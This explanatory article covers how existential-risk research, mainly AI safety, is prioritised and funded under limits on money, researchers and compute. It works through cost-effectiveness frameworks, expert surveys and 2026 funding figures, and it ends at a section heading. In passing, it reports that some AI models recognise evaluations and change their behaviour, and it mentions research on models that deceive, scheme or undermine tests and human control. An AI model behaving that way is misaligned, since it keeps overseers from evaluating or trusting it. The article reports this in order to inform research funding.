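# How existential-risk research is prioritised when money, people and computing power are limited

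## What is being allocated, and what makes one resource the limit?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers trying to reduce these risks study advanced AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and ways of feeding survivors after a disaster. They compete for money, skilled people's time and physical infrastructure, above all the computing power ("compute") used to train, run or study AI models. Most of the money currently goes to AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from doing great harm.

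### Existential risk and the research on it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, the definition excludes a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. Bostrom classed these as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

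Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists existential catastrophes other than extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian government could take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. The loss in each case might be about as large as in extinction. A definition that includes these cases is harder to apply, because people living just after a takeover could not be certain it was permanent. Some philosophers also doubt that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that this depends on contested views about the value of future people and how to weigh suffering against happiness. These disputes affect which projects are candidates for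 a grant. For example, a funder who cares only about extinction has little reason to pay for research on permanent dictatorship.

The research has no sharp border. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found 3,437 documents on existential risk and on global catastrophes more broadly, and sorted them into ten clusters by the works they cite in common. One example from each of four areas gives an idea of the range:

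- In AI safety, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, mentions the value-loading problem, which is roughly how to give an AI system the goals that its makers intend.
- In biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. Their three ways of estimating how often such catastrophes occur gave costs from about 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, then allowed for a 20% chance per century that some catastrophe of any kind ends humanity, and one of the three estimates rose from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000.
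- In nuclear risk, researchers can ask whether the survivors of an all-out war would ever rebuild an advanced civilisation. The answer decides whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe or a terrible setback.
- On food supply, Arnscheidt (2025) publicised a modelling study of how food trade might change after a nuclear war or a worldwide loss of infrastructure. Its abstract describes the trade system as resilient to minor disruptions and vulnerable to major ones.

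A shortage that stops one kind of research project may barely affect another. A few researchers with ordinary computers could produce a cost model like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, but experiments on large AI models can take hundreds of thousands of hours of computing time on specialised chips.

### Money, people and compute

A funder who finds nothing worth supporting this year can invest the money and give it later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord estimated that with a return of a few percent above inflation, the money would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades.

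A researcher's time cannot be saved for later. If a specialist spends 2026 on something else, she can still do only one year of work in 2027. The closest she can come to storing her labour is to use it for something that lasts, such as training a student or raising funds.

Compute is hard to save for later. An hour rented on a chip can't be used once it has passed, and a purchased chip lasts for years but is overtaken by newer ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If that trend continued, the money a funder spent on stockpiling chips would buy four times the performance about three and a half years later. The trend is rough because performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.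 Epoch AI also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

Older chips have not become cheap, though. Rents for Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, fell early in 2026 but by late October were well above their January level. A Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the rise at 54%, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts it at 35%. Both use data from the same firm yet differ, so the direction is more reliable than either figure. The cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A compute budget held in cash since January would therefore have bought fewer H100 hours by the autumn.

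Compute is a fairly recent addition to the list of resources being allocated. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suggested counting resources in dollars or researcher-years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, described the AI safety field at the time as short of funding and researchers, and concluded that trade-offs were inevitable.

### A worked example

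Take an invented field. Each project needs $1 million for salaries and running costs, two senior researchers for a year, and 500,000 chip-hours. The field has $50 million, 20 senior researchers and 4 million chip-hours. Its money would support 50 projects, its people 10 and its compute 8. Every project needs all three, so the field can run only as many as the scarcest resource allows:

projects = min(50, 10, 8) = 8

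Compute is the limiting resource, meaning that its shortage determines how much research gets done and adding money or people would help little. With eight projects running, $42 million is unspent and four researchers have nothing to do.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, researcher-year or unit of compute. In this example, it differs greatly from the average. The field has $50 million and eight projects, an average of $6.25 million per project, but another $6.25 million would add nothing if it stayed in the bank. A 21st researcher would also add nothing. Another 500,000 chip-hours would add a whole project, and the field could buy them with money it already has. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 in the transactions of specialist cloud providers and a preliminary median of $3.53 in advertised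 offers. At those prices, the extra chip-hours would cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million.

Suppose the field goes further and doubles its compute, for $11 million to $14 million. Compute now supports 16 projects, but the field's 20 researchers can run only 10, so people have become the limiting resource. The first million new chip-hours would have been enough, and the other three-quarters go unused.

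Even with unlimited researchers, the $50 million would not fund 50 projects. Every project after the eighth needs extra chips as well as its $1 million, so at the October prices the money would run out after 23 to 25 projects.

| Situation | Money supports | People support | Compute supports | Projects run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| After doubling the compute | 35–39 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
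| Unlimited researchers, chips on demand | 23–25 | no limit | no limit | 23–25 |

The example exaggerates the value of extra compute because it assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of researchers and compute. Researchers who are short of compute can test an idea on a smaller model or choose a question that needs no chips. If the four idle researchers had started two projects that needed no chips, the field would have run ten projects without buying anything. Extra compute would then only have let a pair of researchers switch to a project that uses chips, and its marginal value would have fallen to the difference in value between the two projects.

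Under diminishing returns, each further unit of a resource achieves less than the one before, even when nothing has run out. This happens partly because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. Cotton-Barratt adds that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, he expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of all the resources it will receive. Each doubling then adds about the same chance of success. The benefit of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total, so a researcher-year does ten times as much for a problem that will get 10 researcher-years as for an equally uncertain problem that will get 100. This relationship is an assumption that nobody has measured for existential risk, and it must fail at the extremes because a probability cannot exceed 1.

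When extra money achieves little, the cause may be diminishing returns or a shortage of compute or people. If returns have diminished, a funder might do better to move to another problem. But if compute or people are the limit, leaving would be a mistake when she could pay for more of them.

### Turning one resource into another

The limiting resource changes because people can convert one resource into another, at very different speeds. Renting chips is quick when a provider has spare capacity. Adding new capacity is slower because data centres need electricity. SMM's September 2026 market note, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, describes power construction in China as a key constraint that cannot speed up to match the demand for chips. The amount of compute in an hour of rental also depends on the chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7%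 as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that an hour on Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 by late November. That is roughly three times the October price of an H100 hour, although the B200 does more work in that time.

Money turns into researchers much more slowly. A field can hire people away from other work, but someone must already have trained them. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) lists completing a PhD, making a major career change, founding a research field and training promising students among the activities that produce results only after several years. People already in the field can also recruit others. In his 2014 essay, Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of work later, with double-digit percentage growth until the easiest recruits had joined. He gave no data for this, and he warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make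 it more likely to collapse. Compute can also replace some labour where AI systems do part of the research.

Funders cannot buy calendar time. Some research has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that one stage must finish before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding staff does not shorten the sequence by much. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in the essay, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

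These delays change what the invented field should do first. To use all 8 million of its chip-hours it needs 12 more senior researchers. Say they take five years to train. On Epoch AI's trend a dollar will by then buy about seven times as much chip performance, so the field should start the training now and put off buying most of the chips. (Rents may not follow the trend, and in 2026 they did not.)

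### Timelines and transformative AI

Waiting five years for research is reasonable only if the research will still be useful by then. In AI safety, that depends on timelines, meaning estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, adopted this standard in 2016 and found that most people thought it meant a much smaller change. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* shows the scale by charting six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI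 to set off change on that scale.

Ord's 2026 essay uses a more concrete threshold, which is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and even he leaves a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Because their forecasts are for slightly different things, the gap between their medians is only a rough guide to how far they disagree. The useful number for the invented field is Ord's chance of about one in five that transformative AI comes within five years, before the field's new researchers have finished training.

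A funder can give the next dollar or researcher-year to work that has few resources and little time now, as Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper tentatively recommends. Or she can plan for expected growth, as Ord proposed in 2014. She would then estimate how much money, how many people and how much compute will be available later, use today's resources to increase that supply, and leave for later the work that others will then be able to do better.

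## How can one research project be ranked above another?

Funders comparing projects want to know how much good their next dollar would do in each. Nobody can measure this directly for existential risk, because the catastrophes haven't happened and nobody can observe one that was prevented. So funders break the question into parts they can estimate separately.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

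The best-known method has three parts. Importance is the good that solving the problem would do, tractability is how readily extra resources produce progress, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Coefficient Giving created the framework. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, then helped to develop the formula in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published the article in 2016 under Robert Wiblin's name and last updated it in 2019. Each factor is a ratio:

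| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

When a funder multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar, which is the quantity the funder wants. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation scored tractability qualitatively before this version, so there were no units to cancel.

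A hypothetical problem receives $20 million a year. Solving it completely would do 1,000 units of good, and doubling the money would solve 10% of it. Importance is then 10 units of good per 1% solved, and tractability is 0.1% solved per 1% of extra resources. An extra $1 million increases resources by 5%, so it would do 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 units of good.

80,000 Hours converts each ratio into a score on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios. Suppose solving one problem would cut the risk of extinction by 1% (14 points), the problem gets $10 million a year (8 points), and doubling that funding would solve 1% of it (4 points), for a total of 26. A second problem accounts for a tenth as much risk (12), gets $1 million a year (10), and would be 10% solved by a doubling (6), for a total of 28. An extra person working on the second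 problem should therefore do ten times as much good. 80,000 Hours would still consider the two close, because it has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* points out that the same steps work for projects inside one area. But an applicant can easily cheat by defining her problem narrowly when she counts existing spending ("tests for one kind of deception in AI models") and broadly when she describes the benefit ("preventing AI takeover"). Multiplying importance by neglectedness is meaningful only if both refer to the same problem.

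### Logarithmic returns

The neglectedness factor rests on diminishing returns, and the simplest way to write these down is with a logarithm. Let x be the money an area receives and let its total benefit be

benefit = k · ln(x)

Here k measures how much good each proportional increase does, so every doubling adds about 0.69k. The value of the next dollar is the derivative:

marginal value = k / x

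The constant k combines importance and tractability, and dividing by x accounts for neglectedness. Suppose area A has k = 3 and $300 million in funding, while area B has k = 1 and $20 million.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| k | 3 | 1 |
| Money now | $300 million | $20 million |
| Value of the next $1 million | 3/300 = 0.01 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Best split of the $320 million | $240 million | $80 million |
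| Value of the next $1 million after the split | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The next dollar does five times as much good in B, even though A is the more valuable area overall. At the best split, an extra dollar does equal good in both areas, since otherwise moving money from one to the other would do more good. That happens when each area's share of the money is proportional to its k, so here A gets three times as much as B.

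A single funder usually can't take money away from A and can only add her own. She should give only to B until it has $100 million, when another million is worth 0.01 in either A or B. After that first $80 million, she should split new money three to one between A and B. If A's k were 30 instead of 3, she should start with A, even though it is larger.

Cotton-Barratt gives an argument for why returns should follow a logarithm in fields that contain many separate problems. Such a field might contain ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each group of ten yields about the same benefit, but the groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each equal step in benefit therefore takes ten times as much money as the last.

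The argument for logarithmic returns fails near the beginning or end of a field, and when one discovery matters far more than all the others. It therefore wouldn't apply to AI safety if progress there depends on a single breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt also simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspected that the gap came from the model's fixed list of problems, because real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

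Outside the simulations, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) finds some support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals, falling production costs as industries gain experience, and historical research progress, though none of these data concern rare catastrophes.

A separate line of reasoning leads to nearly the same formula. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, asked what a dollar achieves by bringing a solution forward in time, and he had not set out to reproduce the three factors. His quick version is

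benefit per dollar = p · B / (R · ln(y/z))

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from its present level, z, to a higher level, y. For nuclear fusion, he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. These guesses give about $22 of benefit per dollar.

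Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. If fusion needed a 10,000-fold increase instead of a hundredfold one, the logarithm would only double and the answer would fall from $22 to $11. The exception is a problem that may be impossible, such as building a perpetual-motion machine, where p is so close to zero that no amount of neglect makes up for it.

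### Cost per unit of risk, and the funding bar

Instead of using the three ratios, a funder can estimate what a project costs per unit of risk removed. If a $10 million project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by 0.001 percentage points, it costs $100 million per 0.01 points. These estimates go wrong when people confuse absolute and relative changes. As Thorstad notes, a "20% reduction" may mean a relative fall, such as from 10% to 8%, or an absolute one, such as from 30% to 10%, which removes ten times as much risk.

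A funder who has estimated each project's expected value per dollar can rank the projects from best to worst and fund them in order until the money runs out. The last project she funds sets her funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which she will still make a grant. More money lowers the bar because she can fund projects further down the list.

An example from global health, outside existential-risk research, shows how a project can qualify for funding without changing. In 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its global health bar from 2,000 to 1,000 times a fixed benchmark, so a project worth 1,500 times the benchmark would have missed the old bar but would clear the new one. If returns are logarithmic, halving the bar corresponds to doubling the spending. The charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 times a different benchmark. In July, Coefficient Giving raised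 what it would give to GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175 million to $1 billion, and acknowledged that the marginal dollar would achieve less than in the previous couple of years.

The bar also affects what an applicant has to show. Ranking second doesn't help if only the first project clears the bar, but a project in the middle of a long list may deserve funding if the funder has plenty of money.

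### What would a government's bar imply?

Governments also have a threshold, which is the amount they will pay to save a life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and they give no weight to people who might live in the distant future. Many arguments for reducing existential risk depend on those future people, so an argument that leaves them out should persuade a wider audience.

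They start from published estimates by Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives a combined risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They then propose a ten-year package of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

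- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

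Those assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the benefit-cost ratio above five. The ratio passes 20 if the calculation also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. They also calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.1-point reduction, which is their own judgement. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious settings, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the estimate has little room for error.

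The package is also a poor guide to the value of AI safety research. About $299 billion of its projected $320 billion goes to biosecurity, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. The ratio is an average over the whole package, but a funder choosing between two research projects needs to know how much good additional money would do in each. The argument does support the view that governments spend too little on these risks as a group, at least for anyone who roughly accepts these estimates of the danger.

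### What do experts recommend?

Where nobody can calculate the factors, researchers have asked specialists. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues call the first rating importance and the second tractability, and multiply the two averages into a "promise" score. These five areas came first:

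| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
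| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Neglectedness has no separate score. It affects the ranking only through the word "extra" in the tractability question, and only if respondents considered what others already spend. The small numbers of respondents, shown in brackets, are a bigger worry. Only three or four people rated the first-placed area, and with 76 areas left after O'Brien and colleagues dropped those with too few ratings, some would reach the top by luck. The order within the top 15 also means little, because the first score is only 1.25 times the fifteenth. A five-point scale cannot show that one area is a hundred times better than another, which is the kind of difference the three-factor framework was designed to find.

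The broad pattern seems more reliable than the exact ranking. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while theoretical work on machine learning ranked near the bottom. Detecting hidden abilities in models received the most ratings (16) but ranked sixth. However, respondents chose which areas to rate, and many may have rated the areas they work in.

A second exercise shows how much a ranking depends on the criterion used. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security twice, by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of AI systems came first for importance, while an online collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective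 areas were also among the ten most important.

Specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and two of them are co-founders with equity in the company. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and had independent reviewers look for bias, but a funder should still want a second source before acting on that result.

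*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on importance. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over a five-year horizon. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as the joint most severe risks, and gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. The study also bears on tractability, because the experts judged the risks with and without practical countermeasures. Eighteen risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without countermeasures, and five remained above 10% with them, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks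 and weapons, and extreme concentration of power. A risk that countermeasures barely reduce may be a better subject for new research than one that existing methods already handle.

Consensus documents record what many people accept, but unlike surveys they give no scores. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted it from existing research agendas and revised it over several rounds of comments. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

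A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also named three urgent subjects: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and models that undermine tests and human control. Neither document ranks its priorities by number. A funder can use them to check that she has missed nothing, but not to choose between two projects that both fit the listed priorities.

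The 2026 edition suggests that the 2025 survey is out of date in one respect. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Ordinary testing is therefore less tractable than it seemed to respondents in early 2025, and research into tests that models cannot detect has become more important.

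### Does the framework hold up?

One objection to the formula k/x, which makes the first dollar the most valuable, is that some research achieves nothing below a minimum size. For example, a secure data centre that is only a tenth built protects nobody. In the 2025 survey, experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The widest gap between the ratings was for controlling access to AI systems, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes over two to five years for such areas.

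80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are probably more common within organisations than across whole problems, and that early work on a new problem is valuable partly because it reveals how hard the problem is. This may be true of a problem as broad as AI safety, but it doesn't help someone judging a single expensive project, who should compare whole projects rather than the effect of the next dollar spent on each. If a $60 million programme would do 12 units of good, it does 0.2 units per million, four times as much as the next million in area B. A funder with $10 million could then look for partners to cover the rest, whereas the survey's scoring would have led her to fund something else.

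Neglect can also be a warning, because other funders may have examined an area and found nothing worth funding. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and says that neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only if others neglect it for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people who would benefit. Future generations can't pay or vote, so markets and governments will tend to underinvest in protecting them. It is less clear that ageing is neglected for bad reasons. Few institutes work on its physical causes, partly because many scientists believe that the problem is very hard.

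In the example of areas A and B, B's fivefold advantage disappears if other funders' lack of interest is good evidence that B's true k is 0.2 instead of 1. A funder should find out who has looked at the area before and why they left it. If nobody has looked, the other funders' absence is only weak evidence about k.

A third objection is that the inputs are guesses. Two of Thorstad's corrections, which both seem reasonable, raise the biosecurity estimate from $18–50 per year of life saved to $35,000–100,000, about 2,000 times the original. One allows for other risks of extinction, and the other assumes that spending today lowers risk for a limited period instead of in every future century.

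Errors that large can overturn any ranking. 80,000 Hours therefore trusts only large gaps between scores. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it believes the real differences are smaller. Funders can sometimes replace part of the guesswork with historical data. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore justify spending up to $32 billion a year, and they project that their proposed pandemic measures would cost less. There is no such data for AI takeover, so rankings of research on it deserve less trust.

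Finally, projects can depend on each other. Suppose a new test for hidden abilities in AI models is useless without secure access to the models, and the access is useless without the test. Together they do 10 units of good. A grantmaker who scores each project as if the other won't exist gives both a score of zero. If she instead assumes the other will exist, she gives each a score of 10 and counts the benefit twice.

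She can avoid this by scoring the pair as one project, at 10 units for $20 million. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends that members of large groups ask how people would best be spread across problems, then move towards that spread. But ten projects can form 1,023 different combinations, which is too many to score, so someone who knows the research has to suggest which projects belong together. The 2026 Singapore document is useful because it also groups its priorities by threat. Its entry on biological and chemical weapons covers studies of how much a model helps an attacker, filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A funder could score those three as a single programme.

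## Who pays for the research, and how do they choose?

Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the grants for AI safety in 2026. About a dozen smaller funders provide most of the rest. These funders choose projects in very different ways, and a researcher who could get money from one within a week may have no way to apply to another.

### How much money there is

AI safety received very little funding ten years ago. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, and at $6.56 million in 2016. Its forecast for 2017, described as "a very loose guess", was $10.5 million, though later summaries sometimes give about $9 million. The recent figures in the table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

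| Year | What the figure counts | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Estimated spending, whole field | $6.6 million | not counted |
| 2017 | Forecast spending, whole field | $10.5 million | not counted |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving's commitments | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving's commitments | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving's commitments (AI: expected for the full year; biosecurity: up to September) | over $1 billion | over $150 million |

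The early and late rows measure different things. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work took place, and included safety researchers at companies at a guessed cost of $300,000 each. The later figures are sums promised by one funder, some of them for several years of work. So the hundredfold rise since 2017 exaggerates the growth in yearly research, although the later figures leave out every other funder.

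Even for a single year, the funding total depends on what is counted. For 2025, Coefficient reports $157 million for technical AI safety research alone, and $351 million when security and field-building (training people and founding organisations) are included. The public grant lists of two Coefficient funds add up to $409 million, but one of those funds also covers other catastrophic risks.

Funders have underestimated their own growth. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger warned that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. By September, that giving was on course to reach nearly three times the 2025 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

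Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, gives the broadest overview of the other funders. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects, is one of the smaller funders listed.

| Funder | Expected for AI safety in 2026 | Takes general applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Only for certain kinds of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No |
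| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Rarely funds them |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | No |
| Five smaller funders | $53 million | Four of the five |

The rows add up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient provides 54%. The true total is lower, because some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient supports the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which has its own row for the grants it makes. Several individual figures are also weak. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November, Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's figure includes work on animal welfare and democracy. Without the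 OpenAI Foundation's row, Coefficient's share would rise to 62%. Coefficient's share for 2025 on the same list was about 72%, so funding is becoming less concentrated if the forecasts hold.

Government programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also contribute. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays university teams to study how to interpret and control AI systems. Manifund lists awards of about $1.5 million over one year in its second cycle. (Nvidia has separately promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.)

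AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is harder to estimate, and even a good figure would be hard to interpret. AI Impacts noted that when researchers moved from charities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, their higher salaries may have raised the field's spending by more than its output. The companies' joint giving is easier to track. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of over $10 million in late 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Tallinn. The fund made its most recent grants in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down.

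Money for nuclear risk and for surviving disasters appears to be even scarcer. Longview has a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but does not publish an amount for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but only $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

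All of these sums are small beside what technology firms are investing. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about $390 for every dollar on Manifund's list. The ratio shows how few people outside the companies are working on safety compared with the effort to build AI, but it doesn't measure what a funder's next dollar would achieve.

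### Open calls

In an open call, a funder publishes a list of topics and a deadline, researchers send proposals, and grantmakers (the staff who assess and recommend grants) fund those that meet their standard. Coefficient Giving used one in early 2025, after its staff concluded that technical AI safety now had enough useful lines of research but was short of funding and talent. The call listed several priority directions and had a quicker approval process. Partly because of the call, Coefficient more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

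Open calls reach people the funder has never met, but they also take up applicants' time, which doesn't appear in the funder's accounts. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new project hosted by Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 projects after receiving 581 applications. If each application took a day to write, the 548 unsuccessful ones took more than two working years in total.

Funding calls can be slow, too. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, stopped taking applications for three AI safety calls between May and August 2026. It was due to decide on two in the summer, but by 1 November Manifund had found no announced winners for any of them.

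A call for proposals also depends on somebody having a suitable project to propose. If the most valuable project needs an organisation that doesn't exist yet, there might be nobody to apply to run it.

### Grants that the funder initiates

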